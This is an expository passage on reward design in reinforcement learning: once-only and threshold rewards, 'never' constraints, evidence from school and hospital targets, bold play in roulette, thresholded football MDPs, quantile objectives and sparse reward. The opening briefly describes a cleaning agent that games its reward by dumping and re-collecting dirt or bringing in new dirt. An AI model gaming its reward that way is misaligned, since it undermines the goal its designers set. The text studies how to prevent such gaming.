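Another remedy is to reward each thing only once, which requires a record of what has already been rewarded. If the vacuum cleaner's state includes a list of the pieces of dirt it has collected, and only pieces missing from the list earn a point, it gains nothing by dumping old dirt and collecting it again. It can still gain by carrying in new dirt, as in the 1995 version, because rewarding each thing once removes the loop only if the agent cannot create new things to be rewarded for.

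Sometimes the environment itself prevents repeated counting, so no record is necessary. Osei measures real success with an event count, the number of deliveries of dirt to a bin. This is safe because the grid starts with four pieces of dirt and the agent cannot add more or take any back out of the bin. The same count would be unsafe for a robot that could empty the bin onto the floor.

Rewarding the agent once per square instead of per piece of dirt would stop both tricks, since cleaning new dirt off the same square would earn nothing. But the agent would also have no reason to clean the square again after someone else walked over it in muddy boots. A designer who wants the floor to stay clean is better off giving reward for as long as it is clean. A one-time reward suits jobs that don't need to be redone, such as delivering a parcel.

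Memory can also let a reward function treat the same state differently at different times, as in a simulation by Littman and colleagues. An agent on a coloured grid has to reach a red square without touching a blue one, and then go on to a green square. They note that an ordinary reward function would have to give positive values to both red and green, so the agent might sensibly stop at either. Their version adds a record of which parts of the task are complete. In one layout, a wall of blue squares stands between red and green. The agent walks around the wall to reach red, then straight through it to reach green, because blue is forbidden only until the agent reaches red. A reward that depends only on the current square can't produce this behaviour, because it would have to treat the blue squares the same way on both parts of the trip. Adding the record means planning takes more computation,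 because it increases the number of states from 25 to 98.

### Why a count cannot express "never"

The difference between counting visits and checking whether any occurred matters most for things an agent should avoid altogether. Littman and colleagues' example of a bumpy route and a slippery route shows why a penalty per visit can fail. The bumpy route always touches a bad state once. The slippery route traps the agent in a bad state forever with probability p, but otherwise avoids bad states. The slippery route is the right choice because the designer wants the agent never to touch a bad state.

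As before, the goal is worth 1, each step in a bad state costs r, and γ = 0.8. Counting from the first step after the choice, the goal comes one step later on either route, so it is worth 0.8. The values of the two routes are

bumpy: 0.8 − r,

slippery: 0.8(1 − p) − p × r/(1 − 0.8) = 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr.

The slippery route is better when 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr > 0.8 − r, which simplifies to

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

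At p = 0.1 the condition becomes 0.5r > 0.08, which gives the earlier limit of 0.16. At p = 0.3 it becomes −0.5r > 0.24, which no positive r can satisfy. Littman and colleagues note in a footnote that r below −0.48 would work, but a negative penalty rewards the agent for hitting things. With a bonus of 0.5 per step, the bumpy route is worth 1.30 and the slippery route 1.31. The agent makes the right choice, but only because it might get trapped and collect the bonus forever.

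The penalty stops working at p = 0.2, where the two routes have the same expected discounted number of steps in a bad state. The bumpy route has one certain step, and the slippery route has 0.2 × 5. Above that, the slippery route has the higher count, although it has the lower probability of any contact. The limit depends on the discount factor because being trapped incurs a total discounted penalty of r/(1 − γ), so a penalty can work only if p is below 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, even a 1% slip probability is too high. A designer could lower γ to 0.5, and any penalty above 0.375 would then work at p = 0.3, but the agent would give much less weight to goals that take a long time to reach.

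Adding a memory of past contact solves the problem, and the designer can use it in two ways. The first is to apply the one-off penalty described earlier. The slippery route is then worth 0.8(1 − p) − pr, and it is better than the bumpy route when r > 0.8p/(1 − p). For any p below 1, a large enough penalty now works, but the designer has to know roughly how large p might be to set it. The second is to withhold the goal reward after any contact. The bumpy route is then worth 0 and the slippery route 0.8(1 − p), so the agent chooses correctly whatever p is, without a penalty.

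| Slip probability p | Penalty needed, charged at every step | Penalty needed, charged once | Penalty needed if contact cancels the goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | above 0.16 | above 0.09 | none |
| 0.19 | above 3.04 | above 0.19 | none |
| 0.30 | no penalty works | above 0.34 | none |
| 0.90 | no penalty works | above 7.20 | none |

Littman and colleagues' task language uses cancellation. A single contact with a bad state moves the task's record to a permanent "failed" state, and only a successful task earns a reward. (Their paper says at one point that this leads the agent to take the action for the bumpy route, but that must be a slip, since their argument requires the other one.)

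If touching a bad state cancels the agent's reward, the agent has nothing left to gain afterwards, so it has no reason to finish the job or to avoid hitting anything else. An agent with a one-off penalty would still head for the goal, but it would have no reason to avoid a second collision. A penalty for every collision keeps the agent careful after the first. Which reward is better depends on whether the designer wants to rule out collisions entirely or would rather have one than ten.

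A penalty per visit can substitute for "never" when some policy reaches the goal with no risk of entering a bad state. That policy's expected count is zero, so in a problem with finitely many policies, a large enough penalty will make the agent prefer it to any policy that carries a risk. Problems arise when every policy that reaches the goal carries some risk, because the agent then has to compare nonzero expected counts.

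"Never" is also hard to learn when it has no time limit. Littman and colleagues consider an agent that must stay in a good state forever and can choose between two actions, each with an unknown chance of leaving that state. An action with no chance of leaving succeeds with probability 1, but one with any fixed chance at every step, whether 0.1% or one in a billion, eventually fails with probability 1. No fixed number of trials is therefore enough to tell the two kinds of action apart. The random expiry in their task language solves this. If the requirement has a 10% chance of expiring at each step, the action with a 0.1% chance of leaving succeeds with probability of about 0.99, and a small error in the agent's estimate of that chance causes only a small error in its evaluation of the action.

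### Cases near a pass mark

Many organisations count the cases that reach a fixed level, such as pupils who pass a test or patients seen within a time limit. If X_i is the result for case i and c is the pass mark, the reward is Σ 1[X_i ≥ c]. The threshold applies to each case separately, unlike in the football example, where it applies to the accumulated score. The total doesn't depend on which cases pass, so a planning agent works on the cases it can get to pass with the least effort.

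Suppose a tutor is rewarded for each pupil who passes, and has ten hours to share among four pupils who are 2, 3, 5 and 12 points below the pass mark. Each hour raises a pupil's score by one point. The tutor does best by spending 2, 3 and 5 hours on the first three pupils, who then all pass. The weakest pupil gets no time, and neither would a pupil who had already passed. If the reward were the total number of points gained, every way of sharing out the ten hours would be equally good.

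More time doesn't necessarily help the weakest pupil. Even with 21 hours, the tutor could get only three pupils over the mark, and helping the weakest could not raise that number. With 22 hours, all four could pass.

Real test scores also vary from day to day, which changes the best plan. Suppose each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of two points. If the tutor brings three pupils exactly up to the mark, each has a 50% chance of passing, so the expected number of passes is 1.50. The tutor can raise this to 1.79 by dropping the third pupil as well and spending 4.5 hours on the first and 5.5 on the second, which puts both 2.5 points above the mark on average. The tutor now also has a reason to help some pupils who are already above the mark. An hour spent on a pupil one point above the mark raises the chance of a pass by 0.15, the same as an hour spent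 on the pupil two points below. The first hour spent on the weakest pupil raises that pupil's chance by only about two in a hundred million.

### Evidence from Chicago schools

Teachers and doctors have motives besides their targets, so they won't follow these calculations exactly. But they do plan, and several large programmes have rewarded them for cases that reach a fixed level.

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied two reforms in Chicago's public schools, a set of district rules introduced in 1996 and the federal No Child Left Behind law, introduced there in 2002. The federal law judged schools largely by the share of pupils who reached a proficiency standard. After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the least academically advantaged.

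The tutor example predicts this pattern, which appeared after two separate reforms. But scores alone don't show how teachers spent their time. The weakest pupils might have gained less from the same amount of extra help, or schools might have switched to lessons that suited pupils in the middle. The lack of a gain also doesn't mean that the weakest pupils did worse than before.

### Evidence from emergency departments

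A study of English hospitals comes closer to observing the shift in effort directly. Since 2004, emergency departments in England have had a target for the share of patients they admit, discharge or transfer within four hours of arrival, set at 98% at first and 95% from November 2010. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient over the limit, when the average payment for treating a patient was $140. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) reports that interviews with managers, doctors and regulators suggested that hospitals tried to get as many patients as possible under four hours and did not stop at the required share, so in practice the target worked much like a count of cases under a limit.

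Gruber and colleagues analysed 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They had no data from before the target or from hospitals that didn't have it, so they estimated what waiting times would have been without it. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of patients who left well before or well after the limit, extended it across the range from 180 to 400 minutes, and compared it with the actual numbers, which have a large spike just before four hours. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of the three researchers worked, reports that more than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the limit.

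For patients in the affected range, the target cut the average wait by an estimated 19 minutes, or 8%. A revised version of the study, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), puts the figure at 21 minutes. The researchers doubt that the spike reflects false records, because many hospitals narrowly missed the target and paid fines that a little more recoding would have avoided. Admissions and costs also jump at four hours, which recoding alone would not explain.

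To find out whether this speed came at other patients' expense, Gruber and colleagues examined how new patients' waits varied with the number of people at each stage of the queue ahead of them. Among new patients likely to need more than three hours, waits rose sharply when many existing patients were close to the four-hour limit. The researchers conclude that doctors were moving resources from these new arrivals to patients about to breach the target. They found no such jump for new patients with simpler needs, and they did not find that departments changed the priority of severe and mild cases when they expected to be busy. The shift was temporary and limited to one group, so it was much less extreme than the tutor's plan.

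Some medical decisions changed too. The chance that a patient was admitted rose by 4.6 percentage points, or 12% of the level expected without the target. The extra admissions led to no statistically significant increase in procedures or length of stay, so many of them seem to have been made to meet the target. Total costs over 30 days rose by about 5%.

Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, among patients affected by the target. The relative reduction was largest in the short term and was about 3% after a year. The researchers compared groups of patients to find out why deaths fell. Both the fall in deaths and the reduction in waiting times varied with how ill patients were. Crowding on the wards strongly affected the number of extra admissions, but the fall in deaths did not vary with it. This suggests that shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved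 lives.

These estimates assume that doctors did not systematically choose which patients to speed up. Checks on age and arrival by ambulance supported this, and a check on sex found a small difference of 0.5 percentage points. The estimates also cover only the short-run effect of the limit, with staffing and computer systems held fixed. Still, they are good evidence that moving effort towards cases near a limit can do more good than harm. In emergency departments, patients close to the limit were often seriously ill, and a faster decision could help them. A school pass mark has no comparable link to which pupils would benefit most from an extra hour.

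### Late cases and targets out of reach

Once a patient has waited more than four hours, they count as a failure whatever happens next, so the target gives the hospital no further reason to hurry. The same problem arises with an agent that has already touched a bad state. England's target for planned hospital treatment instead requires that, at the end of each month, at least 92% of the patients still on a hospital's waiting list have been waiting for less than 18 weeks. A patient who is past 18 weeks counts against the hospital every month until treatment starts.

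Quinn, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England*, warn that hospitals near the target might still favour patients who are about to pass 18 weeks over those who already have. The formula itself gives hospitals no reason to do this. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients waiting, 80 of them already late and one more about to become late, and can treat one patient before the count. If it treats the patient who is about to become late, 80 of the remaining 999 are late. If it treats one of the late patients instead, the other patient becomes late and the number is still 80. The result is also the same whether the hospital treats a patient who has waited 19 weeks or one who has waited 50, so a hospital that followed only the formula would treat whichever patient was easiest.

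Quinn and colleagues tested whether an unusual number of hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals, only just met the 92% target. They used monthly data from January 2016 to September 2021 on 128 to 139 trusts a year. The number of trusts spiked at the target in every financial year from 2015/16 to 2019/20 (p < 0.001), even after the government formally removed the fines in 2017/18 and left only closer supervision and other non-financial sanctions. The spike shows that trusts responded to the target, but it doesn't show which patients they moved up the list to meet it.

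During the pandemic, the median share of patients waiting less than 18 weeks fell to 64%, and almost no trust could reach 92%. The test showed no clear spike in 2020/21 (p = 0.063) or 2021/22 (p = 0.090). This is consistent with a target no longer affecting behaviour once it is out of reach, but with so few trusts near 92%, a spike would also have been hard to detect.

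## A threshold on the total score: taking risks when behind, playing safe when ahead

A hospital far below its target gains nothing from treating a few more patients on time. But when a total depends partly on luck, an agent that is far behind can gamble instead.

A roulette player has 50 and needs 100. A bet on red pays even money and wins with probability p = 18/38 = 9/19, so each unit staked loses 1/19 of a unit on average. A player who wanted the most money on average would stop betting and keep the 50. But if only reaching 100 earns a reward, stopping has no chance of success, so the player only has to decide how much to bet.

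Staking all 50 on one spin succeeds with probability 9/19, or 47.4%. The probability for bets of 1 takes more work, which Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, sets out. Let f(x) be the probability of reaching 100 before 0 from a fortune of x, and let q = 1 − p = 10/19. The next spin leads to x + 1 or x − 1, so

f(x) = p f(x + 1) + q f(x − 1), with f(0) = 0 and f(100) = 1.

Rearranging gives f(x + 1) − f(x) = (q/p)(f(x) − f(x − 1)). Each extra unit of money therefore adds q/p = 10/9 times as much to the chance of success as the unit before it. Adding up these steps gives

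f(x) = ((10/9)^x − 1) / ((10/9)^100 − 1),

and at x = 50 this simplifies to 1/((10/9)^50 + 1), which is about 1/195, or 0.5%. The same formula covers larger stakes, because going from 50 to 100 in bets of 10 is like going from 5 to 10 in bets of 1.

| Stake per spin | Probability of reaching 100 | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 940 |
| 5 | 25.9% | 459 |
| 10 | 37.1% | 245 |
| 25 | 44.8% | 100 |
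| 50 | 47.4% | 50 |

The last column explains the middle one. Every run ends at 0 or 100, so the probability of success is the average final fortune divided by 100. That average is 50 minus 1/19 of the average total staked. A player who makes small bets stakes the same money many times, which raises the total staked and lowers the probability of success.

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, whose book Siegrist's article follows, studied a strategy called bold play, in which the gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. They proved that no strategy does better when p is below 1/2. To check this, let F(x) be bold play's probability of success from x. Betting some other amount y first and playing boldly afterwards succeeds with probability p F(x + y) + q F(x − y), and Siegrist outlines a proof that this never exceeds F(x).

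An agent in this position doesn't always need to take the biggest gamble available. With 60 in hand, bold play stakes 40, but another strategy that first stakes 10 has the same 56% chance of success. Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, proves that if bets are limited to an irrational fraction of the target, then from some fortunes it is better to stake slightly less than bold play would.

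The best strategy reverses when the odds favour the player. If red won with probability 20/38, bets of 1 would reach 100 with probability 99.5%, compared with 52.6% for a single bet of 50. Schweinsberg notes that the mathematician Sheldon Ross showed that betting 1 each time is optimal whenever the odds favour the player and 1 is the smallest bet. The reward is the same in both games, but the player does best to finish quickly when bets lose money on average and can take longer when they gain money on average.

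The same switch occurs when totals are normally distributed. A plan whose total has mean μ and standard deviation σ reaches a level c with probability Φ((μ − c)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A larger σ raises this probability when μ is below c and lowers it when μ is above c. Suppose plan A has a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 5, and plan B has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 20. At c = 100, A succeeds with probability 16% and B with 31%. At c = 85, the probabilities are 98% and 60%. An agent that wanted the highest average total would choose A at both thresholds.

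### Solving a match from the final whistle backwards

The roulette player has no time limit, but a football match ends at a fixed time, so the right amount of risk depends on the clock as well as the score. *Thresholded-Rewards Reinforcement Learning* (McMillen, 2006) describes a robot football team that used hand-written rules for this at the RoboCup 2005 competition, such as playing very aggressively when losing with one minute left. The thresholded-rewards model was an attempt to derive such rules instead of guessing them.

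In the larger MDP that McMillen and Veloso build, a state is a triple (s, t, d), where s is the original state, t the number of steps left and d the score so far. A match of h steps starts at (s₀, h, 0). If action a leads from s to s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), it now leads from (s, t, d) to (s′, t − 1, d + R(s′)) with the same probability, where R(s′) is the change in the score. Writing f(d) for the final reward of 1, 0 or −1, the planner works backwards from the end of the match, using

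V(s, 0, d) = f(d),

V(s, t, d) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′, t − 1, d + R(s′)).

The value of a state with t steps left depends only on the values of states with t − 1 steps left, so the planner can calculate each value once. If the score changes by at most m per step, there are on the order of |S|h²m states, where |S| is the number of original states. With |A| actions, the running time is O(|A||S|²h²m). McMillen notes that a naive method, which recalculates the value of every state in every round, takes time proportional to h⁵. For a match of 120 steps, the naive method is on the order of a million times slower.

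In their example, a team chooses one of three plays at each step:

| Play | Team scores | Opponents score | Nobody scores | Average change in goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Offensive | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | −0.01 |

A team that wanted the best average goal difference would use the balanced play throughout. With one step left, the threshold reward gives these expected values:

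| Score | Balanced | Offensive | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One behind | −0.95 | −0.75 | −0.99 |
| Level | 0 | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| One ahead | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

A team that is one goal ahead should defend, while a team that is one goal behind should attack, even though attacking makes the opponents twice as likely to score as the team itself. Conceding another goal doesn't lower the losing team's reward, because a loss by two is worth the same as a loss by one.

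When the score is level with two steps left, the balanced play leads to a lead worth 0.98 with probability 0.05, to a deficit worth −0.75 with probability 0.05, and otherwise to a level score worth 0. Its value is 0.05 × 0.98 − 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0115. This is positive even though no play has a positive average, because the team can choose its second play after seeing the result of the first.

Over 120 steps, these small advantages add up. McMillen and Veloso calculate that a team that always uses the balanced play wins 44.2% of matches, loses 44.2% and ties 11.6%. The optimal policy wins about 50%, loses 35% and ties 15%, for an expected reward of 0.1457. It uses the balanced play when the score is close, attacks when well behind and defends when well ahead. As time runs out, it switches plays at smaller leads and deficits. The optimal team must concede more goals than it scores on average,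 because some of the plays it uses have a negative average goal difference and none has a positive one. It still wins more matches than it loses, because some of its losses are heavy and many of its wins are narrow.

To see whether this depended on the chosen numbers, they generated 5,000 random MDPs of the same form. In all of them, the opponents were at least as likely to score as the team, whichever play the team chose. The policies with the best average goal difference had a mean reward of −0.0659, compared with 0.1971 for the optimal threshold policies. So a weaker team can expect to win more often than it loses if it manages risk well.

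That result depends on an opponent whose behaviour never changes, a limitation McMillen and Veloso acknowledge. A real opponent would also start taking risks when it fell behind, and neither of two perfect planners would have an advantage in an evenly matched game. The figures are better read as the value of adapting to the score when the opponent doesn't.

Most of that value comes late in the match. On 60 of the random MDPs, the optimal policies averaged a reward of 0.1699. A simplified planner that ignored the threshold until 80 steps remained averaged 0.1612 with fewer than half as many states.

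### Why the best action depends on the past

Xu and Mannor's *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* gives a minimal example of how much an agent can benefit from keeping track of its score. The agent first gains or loses 1 point with equal probability. It then chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that gains 1 or loses 2 with equal probability. It succeeds if its final total is at least 0.

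Always choosing the safe action or always choosing the risky action succeeds with probability 0.5. An agent that knows its score can choose the safe action after a gain, which guarantees success, and the risky action after a loss, which succeeds half the time. Its overall probability of success is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The risky action loses half a point on average, so this policy has a lower average total score than always choosing the safe action.

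Xu and Mannor prove that, to choose the best action, the agent needs its state, the time and its total so far, but no other detail of its history. Choosing at random doesn't help either. A randomised policy's probability of success is a weighted average of those of deterministic policies, so at least one deterministic policy is at least as likely to succeed.

Predicting an agent with a threshold on its total score requires knowing its score so far. Two robots in the same place with the same options may behave in opposite ways because one scored earlier and the other didn't. Observers who watched only robots with a comfortable lead might conclude from the robots' careful behaviour that they were cautious by design.

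The switch between playing safe and taking risks can also be abrupt. Suppose a courier can take a main road that always takes 30 minutes or a shortcut that takes 25 or 50 minutes with equal probability. The main road is faster on average, but the courier is rewarded only for arriving on time.

| Minutes left | Main road | Shortcut | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 100% | 100% | either |
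| 30 to 49 | 100% | 50% | main road |
| 25 to 29 | 0% | 50% | shortcut |
| Under 25 | 0% | 0% | either |

Losing one minute, from 30 to 29, makes the courier switch from the safe route to the risky one. A one-minute error in the courier's clock would have the same effect.

Problems with a limit on total cost have this structure. In *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham study agents that maximise the probability of keeping their total cost within a budget, such as a lorry with a strict deadline. They say that an agent can take riskier actions while its accumulated cost is small but should avoid them near the limit. That is right for a courier with between 30 and 49 minutes left, who has a safe way to finish, but wrong for one with 27 minutes, whose only chance is the risky route. They also show that adding the remaining budget to the state turns the problem into MAXPROB,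 which is maximising the probability of reaching a goal. A threshold on a total is therefore equivalent to a set of goal states in a larger state space, namely those in which the agent finishes within budget.

The choice makes no difference at either end of the courier's table. The same is true in McMillen and Veloso's football example once the goal difference exceeds the number of steps left, because at most one goal can be scored per step. The optimal policy then uses the balanced play, but only because the planner breaks ties that way. A team with an unbeatable lead would do equally well by attacking all-out or standing still, unless the reward function penalized effort.

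A threshold can have a similar effect on how long a learner keeps looking for something better. McMillen tested this on a row of 20 squares, where several squares near the start gave half a point per step and the one at the far end gave a full point. The agent had 1,000 steps and explored at random until it estimated that its current policy was likely enough to reach the threshold. With a threshold of 500, slightly more than the agent could collect from the nearby squares, 38% of runs succeeded, compared with 11% for the best-tuned version of a standard method that explores less often over time. But with a threshold of 200, an agent could settle for moving back and forth between a rewarding square and an empty one. Because this already yields nearly 250 points, the agent has no reason to stay on the rewarding square and collect almost twice as much.

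### How hard the planning gets

The backward calculation is fast when scores are small whole numbers. But Xu and Mannor prove that maximising the probability of reaching a target is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP.

The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some set of items has a total value of at least V and a total weight of at most W. The agent meets the items one at a time and can take or leave each one. Taking an item of value v and weight w earns v points, but the agent avoids disaster only with probability 1/2^w. A disaster takes away so many points that the agent can no longer reach the target of V. The probability of avoiding disaster altogether is therefore 1/2 raised to the total weight of the items taken. Some policy reaches V with probability at least 1/2^W exactly when the knapsack problem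 has a solution, so a fast planner could also solve knapsack problems quickly.

McMillen and Veloso's running time is consistent with this because it includes m, the largest change in score per step. A football team whose lead changes by at most one goal per step has few possible totals to track, while an investor who counts every penny of a large portfolio has very many. Xu and Mannor suggest rounding the rewards to a coarser grid. For any ε above zero, this finds a policy whose probability of reaching V is at least as high as any policy's probability of reaching V + ε. The guarantee is weak if many runs end at or just above V. For example, a policy that always finishes with exactly V never reaches V + ε, so a planner using rounded rewards could overlook that policy without violating the guarantee.

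Tracking the total also takes a lot of computation in practice. Hou and colleagues generated problems with 10,000 states and set each budget equal to the lowest achievable average cost. The best policies stayed within budget 64% of the time. Standard value iteration took 478 seconds, compared with about 10 for their best method, which updates each group of connected states only after the groups it depends on. In *Solving Risk-Sensitive POMDPs With and Without Cost Observations*, the same researchers show that the problem becomes PSPACE-hard when the agent can't observe everything that matters, and that if some costs can also be negative, no algorithm can solve every case.

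### Fixing the probability instead of the level

A project manager might want to know how likely a project is to stay within its budget, or what budget would be enough with 85% probability. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) studies how hard both questions are to answer. The budget in the second question is a quantile. For a total X, the α-quantile is the smallest number λ for which P(X ≤ λ) ≥ α. The median is the 0.5-quantile, and in finance quantiles are often called value at risk. An agent with a quantile objective fixes α and tries to maximize the quantile.

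Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, show that this amounts to solving a series of threshold problems. Their method starts with any policy, calculates its quantile λ, and then finds the policy with the smallest probability of ending at or below λ. If that probability is less than α, the new policy has a higher quantile, and the method repeats from that policy. If not, the current policy is optimal. In each round, the state includes the amount still needed to exceed λ, so the resulting policies depend on past rewards, as before.

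Quantile objectives can also encourage gambling, even though they sound cautious. Suppose the roulette player with 50 maximises the median final fortune. Going home gives a median of 50. Playing boldly for 94 succeeds with probability 50.06%, so its median is 94, and the player will choose it despite a 49.94% chance of losing everything.

That choice is also sensitive to small changes in the odds. If the probability of winning a spin were 47% instead of 47.4%, the same plan would fail just over half the time and its median would be 0. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, 2026) gives such sudden changes as a reason quantiles are difficult to optimise when the agent must estimate probabilities from data. It proposes averaging the quantiles just below the chosen one. If the player averaged all quantiles from 40% to 50%,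 the plan to reach 94 would score about 0.6 and going home would score 50.

Smoothing does not fully remove the difficulty. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues use a margin ρ to measure how close policies come to such a jump, and their bound on what the agent loses while learning contains a term of e^(α/ρ). The roulette plan has a margin of about 0.0006, which would make that term about e^787. That is too large for the bound to be useful, although the agent could lose much less in practice. They also prove that in some problems every learning method must lose an amount that grows in proportion to 1/ρ. An earlier algorithm, in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (2025), had a bound that grew exponentially with the number of steps in a run.

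### When the gamble suits the designer

A threshold reward is a good choice if the designer doesn't care how far the total is above or below the threshold. Xu and Mannor give the example of a driver trying to catch a plane, for whom the average journey time matters less than getting there before it leaves. A knockout match is similar. Suppose the robot team is three goals behind with five steps left. If it uses the balanced play at every step, it avoids defeat with probability 0.1%. All-out attack raises that to 2.5%, but leaves the team 1.25 goals worse off on average. In a knockout match the margin of defeat doesn't matter, so attacking is right. In a league that uses goal difference to separate teams with equal points, those goals might matter more than the small chance of a draw.

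The mismatch gets worse when losses can be large. Suppose a trader's software earns a reward only if the year's profit reaches a target, and the profit is 10 short on the last day. One trade gains 5 for certain. Another gains 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 1,000. The threshold reward favours the second trade, even if the possible loss is a million, because the first has no chance of reaching the target. By contrast, software that was already past the target would turn down a trade likely to double the profit if it carried even a slight risk of ending below the target.

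If the size of a shortfall matters, the designer can penalise it with a reward of −max(c − X, 0), where X is the total and c is the target. This leads to the same choices as a reward equal to X but capped at c. The safe trade has a shortfall of 5 and the risky one an average shortfall of 909, so the software takes the safe trade. The roulette player would go home, since the shortfall is 50 without betting and averages 52.6 after a bet of 50.

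Another option is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) defines as the average of all the quantiles up to a chosen level. Suppose two plans both end at 0 in 95% of runs, but in the remaining 5% the first loses 10 and the second loses 10,000. Their 10% quantiles are both 0, but their CVaRs at the 10% level are −5 and −5,000, so an agent that maximised CVaR would choose the first plan.

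A designer who cares about both the average and the target can use what Xu and Mannor call a chance-constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises its average total while keeping the probability of reaching the target above a set minimum. Choosing at random can help. For example, a roulette player who needs at least a 20% chance of reaching 100 could stake the whole 50 with probability 0.42 and otherwise go home, losing only about 1.1 on average. But the minimum can also force the agent to gamble. If the trader's software must have at least a 10% chance of reaching its target, it can only choose the trade that risks 1,000.

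## Sparse reward: why agents struggle to find the goal

An agent that learns by trial and error, without knowing its odds in advance, may never collect an indicator reward, and until it does, it has almost nothing to learn from. A planner that already knows how the world works has an advantage, but it can still miss the reward if it can't search far enough ahead.

### A lock with a million codes

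A lock opens after the right sequence of 20 turns, each either left or right. The reward is 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so a learner that turns at random succeeds about once in a million tries. A try with 19 correct turns earns 0, the same as a try with none. Each failure therefore rules out only the sequence just tried, and even a learner that never repeats a sequence needs about 524,000 tries on average. If the lock clicked at every correct turn, a single try would reveal the whole code.

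Many learning methods work by making rewarded behaviour more likely. The policy-gradient method, for example, changes the policy in the direction

R(τ) × ∇ log π(τ), averaged over the tries τ.

Here R(τ) is the return from a try, π(τ) is the probability of that try under the current policy, and ∇ log π(τ) is the change to the policy that would make the try more likely. If every try returns 0, every term is 0 and the policy does not change. Methods that estimate the value of each action also learn nothing if their estimates start at 0, because each update moves an estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state, both of which are 0. *Competitive Experience Replay* (2019) points out that these algorithms need enough variation in the rewards they encounter, and that random exploration often produces none when goals are hard to reach.

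Getting better at a single turn does raise the learner's chance of opening the lock, but the gain is too small to detect in any practical number of tries. If the learner raises its chance of getting one turn right from 0.5 to 0.6, its chance of opening the lock rises from 0.95 in a million to 1.14 in a million. A learner that starts with some knowledge succeeds far more often. If it gets each turn right with probability 0.7, it opens the lock about once in 1,250 tries, and at 0.9 it does so about once in eight.

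### Planners that cannot see the reward

A planner with a complete model of the lock can easily plan how to open it by working backwards from the open lock, as the football planner did from the final whistle.

Many problems have too many states for this, so the planner searches only a limited number of steps forward from its current state. If it looks ten turns ahead, it compares 1,024 sequences, and all of them score 0 because none is long enough to open the lock. This is a plateau, a region where every option has the same score, so the planner has no basis for choosing between them.

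Planners usually handle large problems with a heuristic, a quick estimate of how good a state is. To guarantee the best plan, the estimate has to be optimistic. A route planner can use straight-line distance because no road is shorter. The equivalent for MAXPROB is an upper bound on the probability of reaching the goal. Steinmetz and colleagues report that planners have no good bounds of this kind. At best, they assign 0 to states they recognise as dead ends and 1 to all others, so a state one step from the goal gets the same estimate as one a thousand steps away.

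Even this crude bound saves some work. *Revisiting Goal Probability Analysis in Probabilistic Planning* (2016), a shorter version of the same study, explains that a planner can often reject an action after lowering the bound for just one of its outcomes. If an action leads to a dead end with probability 0.3, its bound is at most 0.7, so a planner that has found a policy that reaches the goal with probability 0.8 can ignore the action's other outcomes. On 1,089 test problems, searching with a bound of 1 everywhere raised coverage, the share of problems solved, by 9%. With dead-end detection, the gain was 12%.

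Dead ends are easier to detect when the agent has a fixed budget. The planner can assume that every action turns out as well as possible and find the route to the goal that uses the least budget. If even that route needs more than the remaining budget, the state is a dead end.

Loops cause a different problem. Suppose a robot can walk freely between rooms A and B. In room A it can also try a door, which opens onto the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise jams for good. The best attainable probability of success is 0.5 from either room. A standard planning algorithm keeps an estimate V for each room and repeatedly updates it:

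V(A) = max(0.5, V(B)),

V(B) = V(A).

If both estimates start at the upper bound of 1, neither ever changes. Any shared value between 0.5 and 1 satisfies the two equations, so the algorithm can't identify 0.5 as the correct one. A robot that followed the estimates of 1 would walk back and forth forever and never use the door, because walking to B appears to be worth more. If each step carried a penalty, the total penalty for endless walking would grow without limit and the algorithm would correct its estimates, but this problem has no step penalty.

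Starting both estimates at 0 gives the right answer, but the estimates are then no longer upper bounds, so the planner can't use them to reject actions. A 2011 repair, FRET ("find, revise, eliminate traps"), keeps the upper bounds. The planner searches until its estimates settle, removes any loops that never reach the goal, and searches again. The original version looks for loops among all the actions that tie for best. At the start almost every state has an estimate of 1, so this can mean checking nearly every state the agent could reach. Steinmetz and colleagues check only the actions the planner has selected, which raised coverage by 32% on problems with loops. A time limit avoids the difficulty because the agent can never return to a state with the same number of steps remaining.

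### Exploring on purpose and starting closer

An agent can improve its chances of finding the goal, without any change to the reward, by seeking out states it has rarely visited. In a corridor of 100 rooms with the reward at the far end, an agent that wanders at random takes about 10,000 steps to reach it, while one that heads for unvisited rooms takes about 100.

Whether this helps with the lock depends on what the learner can see. Suppose the lock resets at the first wrong turn and shows how many turns were correct. The reward is still 0 until the lock opens, but a learner that tries to get further each time needs at most 21 tries, because after each failure it knows which way to turn at that point. On the original lock, the learner can only avoid repeating sequences.

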